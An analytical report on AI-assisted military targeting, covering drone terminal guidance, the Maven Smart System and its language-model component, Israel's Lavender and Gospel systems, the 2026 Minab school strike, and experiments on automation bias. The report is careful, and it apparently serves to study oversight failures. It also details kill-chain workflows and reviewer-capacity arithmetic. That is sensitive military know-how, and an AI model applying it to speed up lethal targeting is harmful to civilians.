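Suppose that soldiers fire 1,000 shots and choose the wrong target for 50 (5%) of them. If 30% of shots hit, 15 of those 50 hit a wrong target. If aim assistance raises accuracy to 80%, 40 do. Wrongful hits rise by a factor of about 2.7, although the soldiers choose targets as well as before.

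More accurate shooters need fewer shots to hit the same number of valid targets. At 30% accuracy, the soldiers need 1,000 shots to hit 285 valid targets, but at 80% they need only 375.

| | 30% accuracy, 1,000 shots | 80% accuracy, 1,000 shots | 80% accuracy, 375 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid targets hit | 285 | 760 | 285 |
| Wrong targets hit | 15 | 40 | 15 |
| Misses | 700 | 200 | 75 |
| Wrong targets hit per 100 valid ones | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

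The last row does not change because accuracy cancels out. If *e* is the share of shots at wrong targets and *a* is the accuracy, the ratio of wrongful to valid hits is (*e* × *a*) / ((1 − *e*) × *a*), or *e* / (1 − *e*). For the same military effect, better aim therefore leaves the number of wrongful hits unchanged and cuts misses by almost nine tenths. On these assumptions, aim assistance is the safer way to reach a fixed goal.

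However, armies may not keep the goal fixed. CSIS reports that one or two guided drones can often do the work of eight or nine, and the reply relies on this saving. But an army could use the spare drones to attack more targets. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot described a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank, and said that "without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it". Guidance made a new attack possible in that case rather than replacing several inaccurate shots, and every new attack carries its own risk of a wrong choice.

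The share of wrong choices could change too. A pilot who no longer has to concentrate on the controls can pay more attention to the screen, but locking on from farther away means choosing from a smaller, grainier picture. CSIS also found that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. The software makes up for their lack of flying skill but not for a lack of practice in telling vehicles apart. If the share of wrong choices doubled from 5% to 10%, wrongful hits would rise from 5.3 to 11.1 per 100 valid ones, regardless of how accurately the system aims. A hit on the first shot also removes the pause after a miss, when the shooter might have noticed the mistake.

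Another argument for guidance is that military vehicles, unlike a farmer's truck, often have jammers nearby. The example does not account for this, because it assumes that valid and wrong targets are equally easy to hit. Suppose that unguided drones hit 15% of the valid targets and 45% of the wrong ones. They then hit almost 16 wrong targets for every 100 valid ones. If guidance raises both rates to 80%, the figure falls to 5.3. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones, but guidance should help against jamming mostly when the target is a real military one.

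### From aiming to selecting

The argument so far depends on a person finding the target, but these products can help with that too. SMASH users can identify a target by themselves or with guidance from a detection system, according to Defense Advancement. Ukrainian drone modules likewise combine terminal guidance with software that helps the operator recognise objects and lock on, according to a speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*. One such module, ZIR, can detect infantry, tanks and trucks from a kilometre away, and it also detects civilian cars. If the operator looks only at the objects ZIR highlights, the software has already narrowed the choice of targets.

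CSIS writes that recognition software can go beyond listing targets and advise an operator which threat to engage first, although in early 2025 Ukrainian forces were mostly limited to basic recognition and tracking. SOFREP describes ATLAS as an aid to "identifying, prioritizing, and engaging" threats. A crew that fires the gun itself but always follows the machine's first suggestion is using a decision-support system.

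This ambiguity led to a public dispute in 2019. The Army had asked companies and academics for help with its Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS). It wrote in the request that ATLAS would let vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than the manual process, which covers everything from finding a target to attacking it. Quartz published the details under a headline about "AI-powered killing machines", and the Army began changing the request, as Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019) reports. An Army official said the programme was not about "putting the machine in a position to kill anybody", according to OODA Loop. By 2020, the Army had changed "Automated" in the name to "Aided".

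The new text, which Boing Boing quotes, said that autonomous functions in weapons remained subject to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. News reports disagreed about what that guaranteed. OODA Loop wrote that the directive requires a human veto, while DSIAC's *U.S. Army Clarifies Rules on Autonomous Armed Robots* (2019) said that humans would always make the final decision. These safeguards differ because a weapon with a veto fires if the person does nothing. Horowitz notes that US policy does not require a human in the loop, which counts against DSIAC's stronger reading. The Army's assurance was also about killing, while much of what ATLAS automates comes earlier, when the crew identifies possible targets. Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* treated the change as a revised description of the programme, which would leave the software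 unchanged.

A machine can also select a target by accident. After lock-on, a drone follows only a pattern in its video, so if the target passes behind trees or into shadow, the software may lock on to something else that resembles it. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. It could just as easily have hit a passing car. An artillery shell can't be recalled either, but it can't switch targets in flight. Azhnyuk's company has worked on holding the lock through shadows and tree cover, which should make such switches rarer. Designers must still decide whether a drone that loses its target must break off or may look for another, in which case the machine chooses what to hit.

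Some developers want the AI to choose the target. CSIS describes The Fourth Law's plan to add automatic targeting to its terminal guidance, so that a pilot would only launch the drone and assign it a point on the map. Ukraine's defence ministry says that AI on its long-range drones analyses live video to identify military equipment in the last phase of flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably already used drones that select targets without an operator. It can be hard to tell from outside which kind of system carried out a strike. Janes's source counted "AI guidance and targeting" together, so the count doesn't show how many of the Hornets were flying towards a target a person had chosen.

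## Systems in which AI recommends targets and a person approves

Large decision-support systems search images, intercepted signals and intelligence files, propose targets and suggest how to strike each one. The best documented is the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. US combatant commands and NATO allies use it, and CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, about four times as many as in May 2025.

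### From data to strike in the Maven Smart System

Maven starts by putting data from many sources on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Before Maven, analysts consulted several systems that did not exchange data, and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Combining the sources is probably the least controversial thing Maven does, because analysts see the same evidence as before, but sooner.

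Computer-vision models then label possible targets in the imagery, and analysts check the labels. Before anyone may attack a labelled object, someone must nominate it as a target, legal advisers must review it and a commander must approve it. A former defence official told the Washington Post that the commander is usually a three-star general or admiral (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

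Fixed sites such as bases and depots can also enter the process from a database of thousands of possible enemy locations kept by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Each entry has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. Maven takes in intelligence files as well as live video, so it could recommend a building that no camera has filmed recently.

Once a user selects a target, an algorithm uses time to strike, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it. The user picks one, orders the strike in the same program and watches the result through the sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those transfers slowed the process, but each one also gave someone a reason to look at the target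 again.

The last step is damage assessment, which formally has three stages. According to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the first two cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A strike can pass the first two stages even if the building it destroyed was mistakenly chosen as the target.

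Maven therefore recommends both what to attack and which weapon to use. Only a mistake about the target can put a school on the strike list, but a poor choice of weapon can still waste a missile or endanger people nearby.

### What language models add

Palantir connects Maven to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The model has so far been Anthropic's Claude, though the Pentagon began replacing it in 2026 after a dispute over the limits that Anthropic sets on its use. An analyst can ask the model about the battlefield in plain English and get information and proposed courses of action. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, said language models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns across time. Claude also scans and summarises documents, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026),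 a report for the news site Semafor. An officer who reads only a summary can't notice what it left out, much as an Aegis officer can't notice a track that the software has removed from the display.

An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, together they make targeting 50 times as fast.

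Accounts differ on whether Claude recommends targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The difference may be small in practice, since the software is recommending targets if officers nominate whatever it marks as interesting.

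### Twenty people, and a thousand targets in a day

The comparison of about 20 people with more than 2,000 comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024. The larger cell handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. The smaller cell matched its results, but in an exercise rather than a war.

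The first large test in war came on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. CSIS writes that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 after a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what it was programmed to do and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

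Striking more targets a day increases the number of wrongful strikes, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose one approved target in 200 is a civilian building. At 100 strikes a day, an armed force hits such a building every two days on average. At 1,000 a day, it hits five daily. To keep the daily number of wrongful strikes constant, the reviewers would have to cut the error rate to one in 2,000 while handling ten times as many targets.

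### Gospel and Lavender

Two Israeli systems have narrower functions. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender recommends people. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

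According to these officers, early in the war that began in October 2023 the army checked several hundred of the names by hand, found about 90% correct and authorised wide use of the lists. An officer might then spend about 20 seconds on a name before a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked as a militant.

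If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Reviewing all 37,000 at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each it would take more than 2,300 shifts.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about wording, since software that combines several pieces of intelligence into one score is making a prediction even if its owner calls it something else. Whether analysts examine each target independently is a factual question that outsiders can't check.

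Later reporting has attributed the problem more to the confidence levels that commanders accepted than to the algorithm. Dwoskin (2024) reported in *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war*, a Washington Post investigation, that officers originally needed two pieces of intelligence from human analysts to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one when the war began. Abraham's sources had already said that the number of people on the list kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold.

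An average error rate hides the effect of lowering that bar. Suppose that 95% of the 20,000 people with the highest scores are militants, and that a commander who wants more targets adds the next 17,000. If 90% of the whole list are militants, only about 84% of the added people are. The first group contains 1,000 wrong names and the second contains 2,700. Most of the errors therefore come from the commander's decision to extend the list, with no change to the algorithm.

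### How much time a reviewer has

Review time can be estimated the same way for a campaign like the one in Iran. If *N* reviewers are on duty for *H* hours and have *T* targets to review, each target gets an average of 60 × *N* × *H* / *T* person-minutes.

| Reviewers on duty for 24 hours | Targets to review | Person-minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 29 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 7 |
| 20 | 100 | 288 |
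| 5 | 100 | 72 |

These staffing numbers are illustrative. The US military has not published how many people reviewed targets on the first day in Iran, and the 20 people at Scarlet Dragon were a whole targeting cell, which also had other work to do. The time per target is also divided among everyone who reviews it, so if an analyst, a lawyer and a commander share 29 minutes equally, each has less than ten. The same formula can be used to calculate how many staff a given standard of review would require. At two person-hours per target, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would take about 83 people on duty at all times.

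The strike count doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because many of the targets had been identified before the war. The United States had spent decades developing plans and targets for a war with Iran. The Israeli military says that it and the Americans spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and planners added hundreds more sites in the weeks before the attack. If reviewers had already vetted 900 of the 1,000 targets thoroughly, they could give most of the day to the other 100, as in the lower rows of the table.

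But a careful review goes out of date. A building that was reviewed for five hours in 2013 and not since may be a more dangerous entry than one reviewed for ten minutes last week. Albergotti's sources said that people normally review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, which is when the number of reviewers matters most. The information they compare the target with also matters, and experiments on automation bias suggest that people may not really check a target even when they have ample time.

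### The Minab school strike

US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the strikes. President Trump at first blamed Iran. A preliminary military inquiry found that the United States was responsible, according to people who described its findings to The New York Times.

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. They also show that the watchtowers disappeared, that the site gained three entrances for the public, and that someone marked out a sports field on the asphalt and gave the walls a coat of blue and pink. The school had also appeared online for years, including in Iranian business listings. The base next door remained in use, and US forces attacked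 it the same day.

The DIA's targeting data still labelled the building as military when Central Command received it. One reason may be that the agency had focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy. Another is the age of the central target database. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

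In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports a similar account from a US official, who told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as many as seven years earlier but that the people who developed targets did not know of it.

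The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected places such as schools and hospitals, which offered a separate chance to catch the error. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon office that was updating them, told AP that staff knew the lists were out of date. He said the work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office.

The Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays a CNN report. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the alerts identified the building as a school, but re-verifying the intelligence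 would have shown that it was one.

Officers at Central Command used the DIA's data to create the coordinates for the strike. US doctrine also includes an optional check of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted this building. The public also does not know who gave the final approval.

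Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, points out that a lawyer who relied on the DIA's label could not have found the mistake. Nor could anyone else in the chain who relied on it. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each checked entries against their own evidence and missed one wrong entry in ten, together they would miss only one in 1,000. If all three only consult the same database, they will all miss an error in it, however long each one looks.

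Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and the school's staff called parents to collect their children. The time of the strike on the school is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at around 10:45, but one father told the Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States operates among the countries in the war.

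The number of missiles is also in dispute. Just Security writes that three hit the compound. In its account, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first and called their parents, and the second hit that room. The father remembered two more blasts five or ten seconds after the first. If he is right, the principal had no time to move anyone, and nobody watching the first impact could have stopped the other missiles. AP could not establish how many hit the school. Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack also struck 12 other structures in the adjacent Guard compound.

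Within a week, the first two stages of the damage assessment had indicated that the United States hit the school. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with people involved in the strike. This kept useful information from commanders who were still attacking Iran. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and added AI checks, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

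Published death tolls range from 157 to 182. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, individually identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and counts at least 95 wounded. It told AP that the true death toll could be as high as 168, which is also the Iranian authorities' total. The authorities' breakdown is unclear. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) quotes an announcement of "at least 110" dead schoolchildren, but the 66 boys and 54 girls it lists add up to 120.

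The New York Times reports at least 175 deaths, citing Iranian officials, and a group of senators repeated that number in a letter to Hegseth (U.S. Senate, 2026). Cohen's article gives the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults, from Iranian state media. The 168 may be the total number of dead rather than the number of children. The Airwars count is the best supported because it is based on identified people.

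### Disputed accounts of AI's role

Reports disagree about how much AI contributed to the Minab school strike, and nearly all of them rely on anonymous sources. The newest detailed report is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which Chennamkulath (2026) summarises in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

| Account | Sources | Main failure | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
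| The New York Times, 11 March | People briefed on the preliminary inquiry | Nobody checked outdated data | Unlikely to have caused the error |
| Washington Post in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 11 March | More than a dozen people in the US and Israel | Probably wrong intelligence about the location | Maven suggested and ranked targets for the campaign; its role at the school is unclear |
| Albergotti, 18 March | Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing | Analysts missed the school or failed to record it | Not to blame, and might have caught the error |
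| Bloomberg in Chennamkulath, September | Officials familiar with the investigation | Old intelligence, a wrong classification and too little time | Overreliance on AI was one of several failures; Maven recommended the site |

The March accounts and Bloomberg's can be reconciled. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have produced the mistake, and everything that has come out since supports them, because the wrong label was years old and had come from people. Bloomberg's sources described what happened to the label afterwards. Software can pass on an error it did not create, and people can trust the result more than they would have trusted the original file. Just Security raised this possibility early, warning that Maven might have given an old misclassification "a false aura of analytical confidence".

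Bloomberg's sources knew of a later stage of the inquiry than the people who spoke in March, so their account should carry more weight on what the investigators concluded. Albergotti's account relies partly on how the US military normally chooses targets. One former official told the Washington Post that the building was probably on a list long before the war, and warned against assuming that Maven was involved. This is a good argument that AI did not discover the site, but a system that ranks thousands of old entries can still recommend one of them and put it at the top of the list for the first morning.

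Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. An internet search could have found the school, and computer vision can compare old and new satellite images for changes such as a new wall. But the military's common practice was to run that comparison only after a human reviewer had noticed something odd, and a reviewer who saw only the current image had little reason to suspect a problem. Some targeting experts now want every target automatically checked against public map services, with any mismatch sent to a person.

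People have bombed the wrong building because of old data without using AI. In 1999, US aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The resemblance to Minab supports the view in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), which also cites two deadly US strikes in Afghanistan, in 2015 and 2021.

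Still, the 1999 case doesn't settle whether AI made the Minab strike more likely. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. Pace is the clearest example. If CSIS is right that Maven raised the possible number of strikes tenfold, planners without it would have had to postpone most of the first day's targets. The school might have stayed on the list, but commanders would have had fewer entries to verify and less reason to bypass the warnings. But the base next door was a priority target, so the school might have been among the first 100 even without Maven.

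Records from inside the system could settle much of this. They might show whether Maven proposed the building or merely displayed a target planners had already chosen, how it ranked the site, and who dismissed the warning about old data. An officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation's findings in April. In October Bloomberg reported that the document had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections of 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

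## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

In a recommendation architecture, the person who approves a target has to catch the machine's mistakes. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how well people do this, mostly with simulated aircraft rather than real target lists. They have found that people sometimes rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias, and sometimes reject its advice even though it is correct or more reliable than the alternative, which is called algorithm aversion.

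### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a school because the software labels it a barracks. Automation bias also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an officer overlooks an attacking aircraft because the software never flagged it.

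In an experiment with 80 students, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people catch a computer aid's mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the set-up. The students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

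Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today (2000). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they could have caught the mistake by checking the gauges or the map.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid got right and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If students relied on a worse aid in the same way, it would stop helping once it was wrong on about one event in five. But this score weights every event equally, and the harm from one wrongly approved strike can outweigh the benefit of many correct ones.

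Professional pilots make such errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a computer falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, but later said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Many studies report automation bias, but others found little or none, even at similar levels of automation (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*).

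### Why people stop checking

One explanation for why people miss a machine's mistakes is that checking takes effort, which seems unnecessary when the machine is usually right. Another is that people work less hard when they share a task. They clap less loudly in a group than alone, for example, and Aviation Today reports that they also make less effort when a computer is part of the team. They also feel less responsible for the result, and may defer to the computer as an authority.

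Skitka's results fit the idea of shared responsibility, since students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so people can evidently rely too much on a machine without overestimating its accuracy.

Vigilance also fades when failures are rare, because someone who has checked 100 recommendations and found nothing wrong has less reason to look closely at the next. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and became so comfortable with it that he drove past motorway exits while busy with emails and calls. The paper also cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera of experiments in which people made significantly more errors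 with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

People under time pressure have less chance to check a machine's output, but the effect on their judgement is less clear. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested people on planning missile strikes. Under time pressure, participants used the software significantly more often, but the way they solved the problem did not clearly change.

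The display matters too, because it can lead users to compare the answers in a list or to look for a reason to object to a single highlighted answer. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied this for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. They gave 64 students a printed table of missiles and targets and asked them to choose a missile for a target that had just appeared. Each student did this once with icons showing the computer's ranking of three candidate missiles and once without. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because of an intelligence report that the computer could not take into account.

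The icons made the students faster, whether or not the ranking was correct. They did not significantly improve accuracy overall, and students who saw a wrong ranking gave more wrong answers than students who saw a correct one. Cummings and Guerlain caution that this does not show that the wrong ranking caused the extra errors, because those students also had an extra report to consider, which may have made their problem harder.

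The two researchers then removed the ranking from the next version of the design. The software would still work out which missiles could reach a target in time, which is tedious when there might be 128 in the air, but the operator would choose among them unaided. The Maven Smart System, by contrast, ranks weapons for its users, so an officer who reads its list starts with the weapon at the top.

### An aircraft-identification test in nine countries

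Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to targeting. They asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds with time limits and partly hidden aircraft. They gave a first answer, usually received advice that the survey attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

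Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. As they predicted, people with a middling AI background were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice, with a 25% chance, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

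Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so these percentages measure how willing people are to defer to AI rather than how biased they are. People in the middle of the curve may have followed more bad advice, but they may also have accepted more useful corrections.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin looked at good and bad advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to compare an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively trained and tested or still in testing.

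The researchers counted errors only for AI advice given in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
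| "Rejected" correct advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, but these figures understate the problem because the advice was correct in about half of the trials. The rates are 8.3% and 18.2% when only trials with wrong advice are counted and the results are adjusted for differences in practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

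Cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' better results, but they did not test this. The public took the survey in 2022, and AI tools became much more common over the next three years. The cadets were also better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested, so some of the public's apparent automation bias may have been sensible. The adjusted figures account for practice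 scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly.

Alternatively, the cadets may simply have been stubborn. A group that ignored all advice would never follow wrong advice, so the cadets' low rate of doing so suggests good judgement only if they also accepted correct advice. The published figures seem to show that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in about 44% and 45% of trials.

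However, these figures appear to include people who already agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues counted a rejection whenever someone received correct advice and did not switch, and an example screen from the survey shows advice that matches the participant's first answer. If half of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that they rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, so most of these cadets had probably kept an answer that was already right.

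A rough correction assumes that the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice. In that case, about 199 of the 258 correct recommendations matched the cadets' first answers, and about 59 could have corrected a mistake. Cadets changed roughly 29 answers, so they rejected correct advice about half of the time when they needed it. By the same calculation, the public rejected it about 80% of the time. Neither number is precise, because the cadets' estimate rests on few trials and the time limits probably made first answers less accurate than in practice. But they suggest that the cadets were better than the public at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice, and that aversion was common in both groups.

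The test also differed from real targeting in ways that could matter more than the difference between the groups:

- Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, because nobody had a chance to correct an answer without first receiving advice.
- Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas Maven's analysts check labels that the software has already applied.
- About half of the advice was wrong. A system in service should be wrong far less often, and rare failures are what make vigilance fade.
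- The cadets took a 12-minute survey in which nobody could die. Real stakes might make people check harder, but the stress of combat might also make them check worse.

### The value of a human check

How much a human check achieves depends on the machine as well as the person. Let *e* be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the person catches, and *r* the share of valid recommendations that the person wrongly rejects. For *N* recommendations:

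wrongful approvals = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

valid targets lost = *N* × (1 − *e*) × *r*

The table applies this to 1,000 recommendations. In the second case, the machine makes a tenth as many errors, but the person has become less alert and catches only 20% of them.

| | *e* = 10%, *c* = 50%, *r* = 5% | *e* = 1%, *c* = 20%, *r* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the person catches | 50 | 2 |
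| Wrongful approvals | 50 | 8 |
| Valid targets lost | 45 | about 50 |
| Share of the machine's errors that get through | 50% | 80% |

The better machine with the less alert checker is safer, with 8 wrongful approvals instead of 50. But the checker misses a larger share of the machine's errors, and almost all of the safety now comes from the machine. If the machine's error rate rose back to 10% in an unfamiliar place, such as the jungle or snow where Maven's early models failed, and the checker stayed as inattentive, wrongful approvals would rise to 80. Using the better machine to process ten times as many recommendations would also lead to 80 wrongful approvals.

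A check reduces total harm when *e* × *c* × *W* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *r* × *M*, where *W* is the harm of a wrongful engagement and *M* is the harm of losing a valid target. In the first case, the check prevents 50 wrongful approvals and loses 45 valid targets, so it is worthwhile even if the two errors are equally harmful. In the second, it prevents two and loses about 50, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful engagement does more than about 25 times as much harm as a lost target. That is easy to believe if the alternatives are hitting a school and attacking a depot a day late, but harder to believe if the lost target is a missile on its way to a crowded ship.

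Experiments give only rough values for *c*. Skitka's students caught about 35% of the aid's wrong instructions. In the West Point test, cadets caught about 69% of the machine's errors if 23% of their first answers were wrong, as in practice, and another 8% became wrong after bad advice. The same calculation gives about 34% for the public. Subtracting only the 8.3% from 100% would overstate the cadets' catch rate, because some of them made the same mistake as the machine before they saw its advice. An officer who misidentifies an aircraft in the same way as the software will approve the error even without automation bias.

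### Why a second reviewer may add little

Adding reviewers who rely on the same file doesn't help catch the errors that the file conceals, such as the outdated database entry for the Minab school. Suppose that for 45 of the 100 wrong recommendations in the first case, the file describes a school as a barracks and contains nothing that contradicts the label. A good reviewer catches 50 of the other 55. A second reviewer, equally good, catches four or five more, which leaves about 45, instead of the 25 that would remain if the two missed errors independently. A third adds almost nothing. If *s* is the share of errors that the file conceals and *k* is each reviewer's catch rate for the rest, *n* reviewers together miss a share of *s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *k*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which never falls below *s*.

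Adding reviewers also means more valid targets are rejected. In the first case, the number rises from 45 to about 88 if either of two reviewers can reject a target and each independently rejects 5% of the valid ones.

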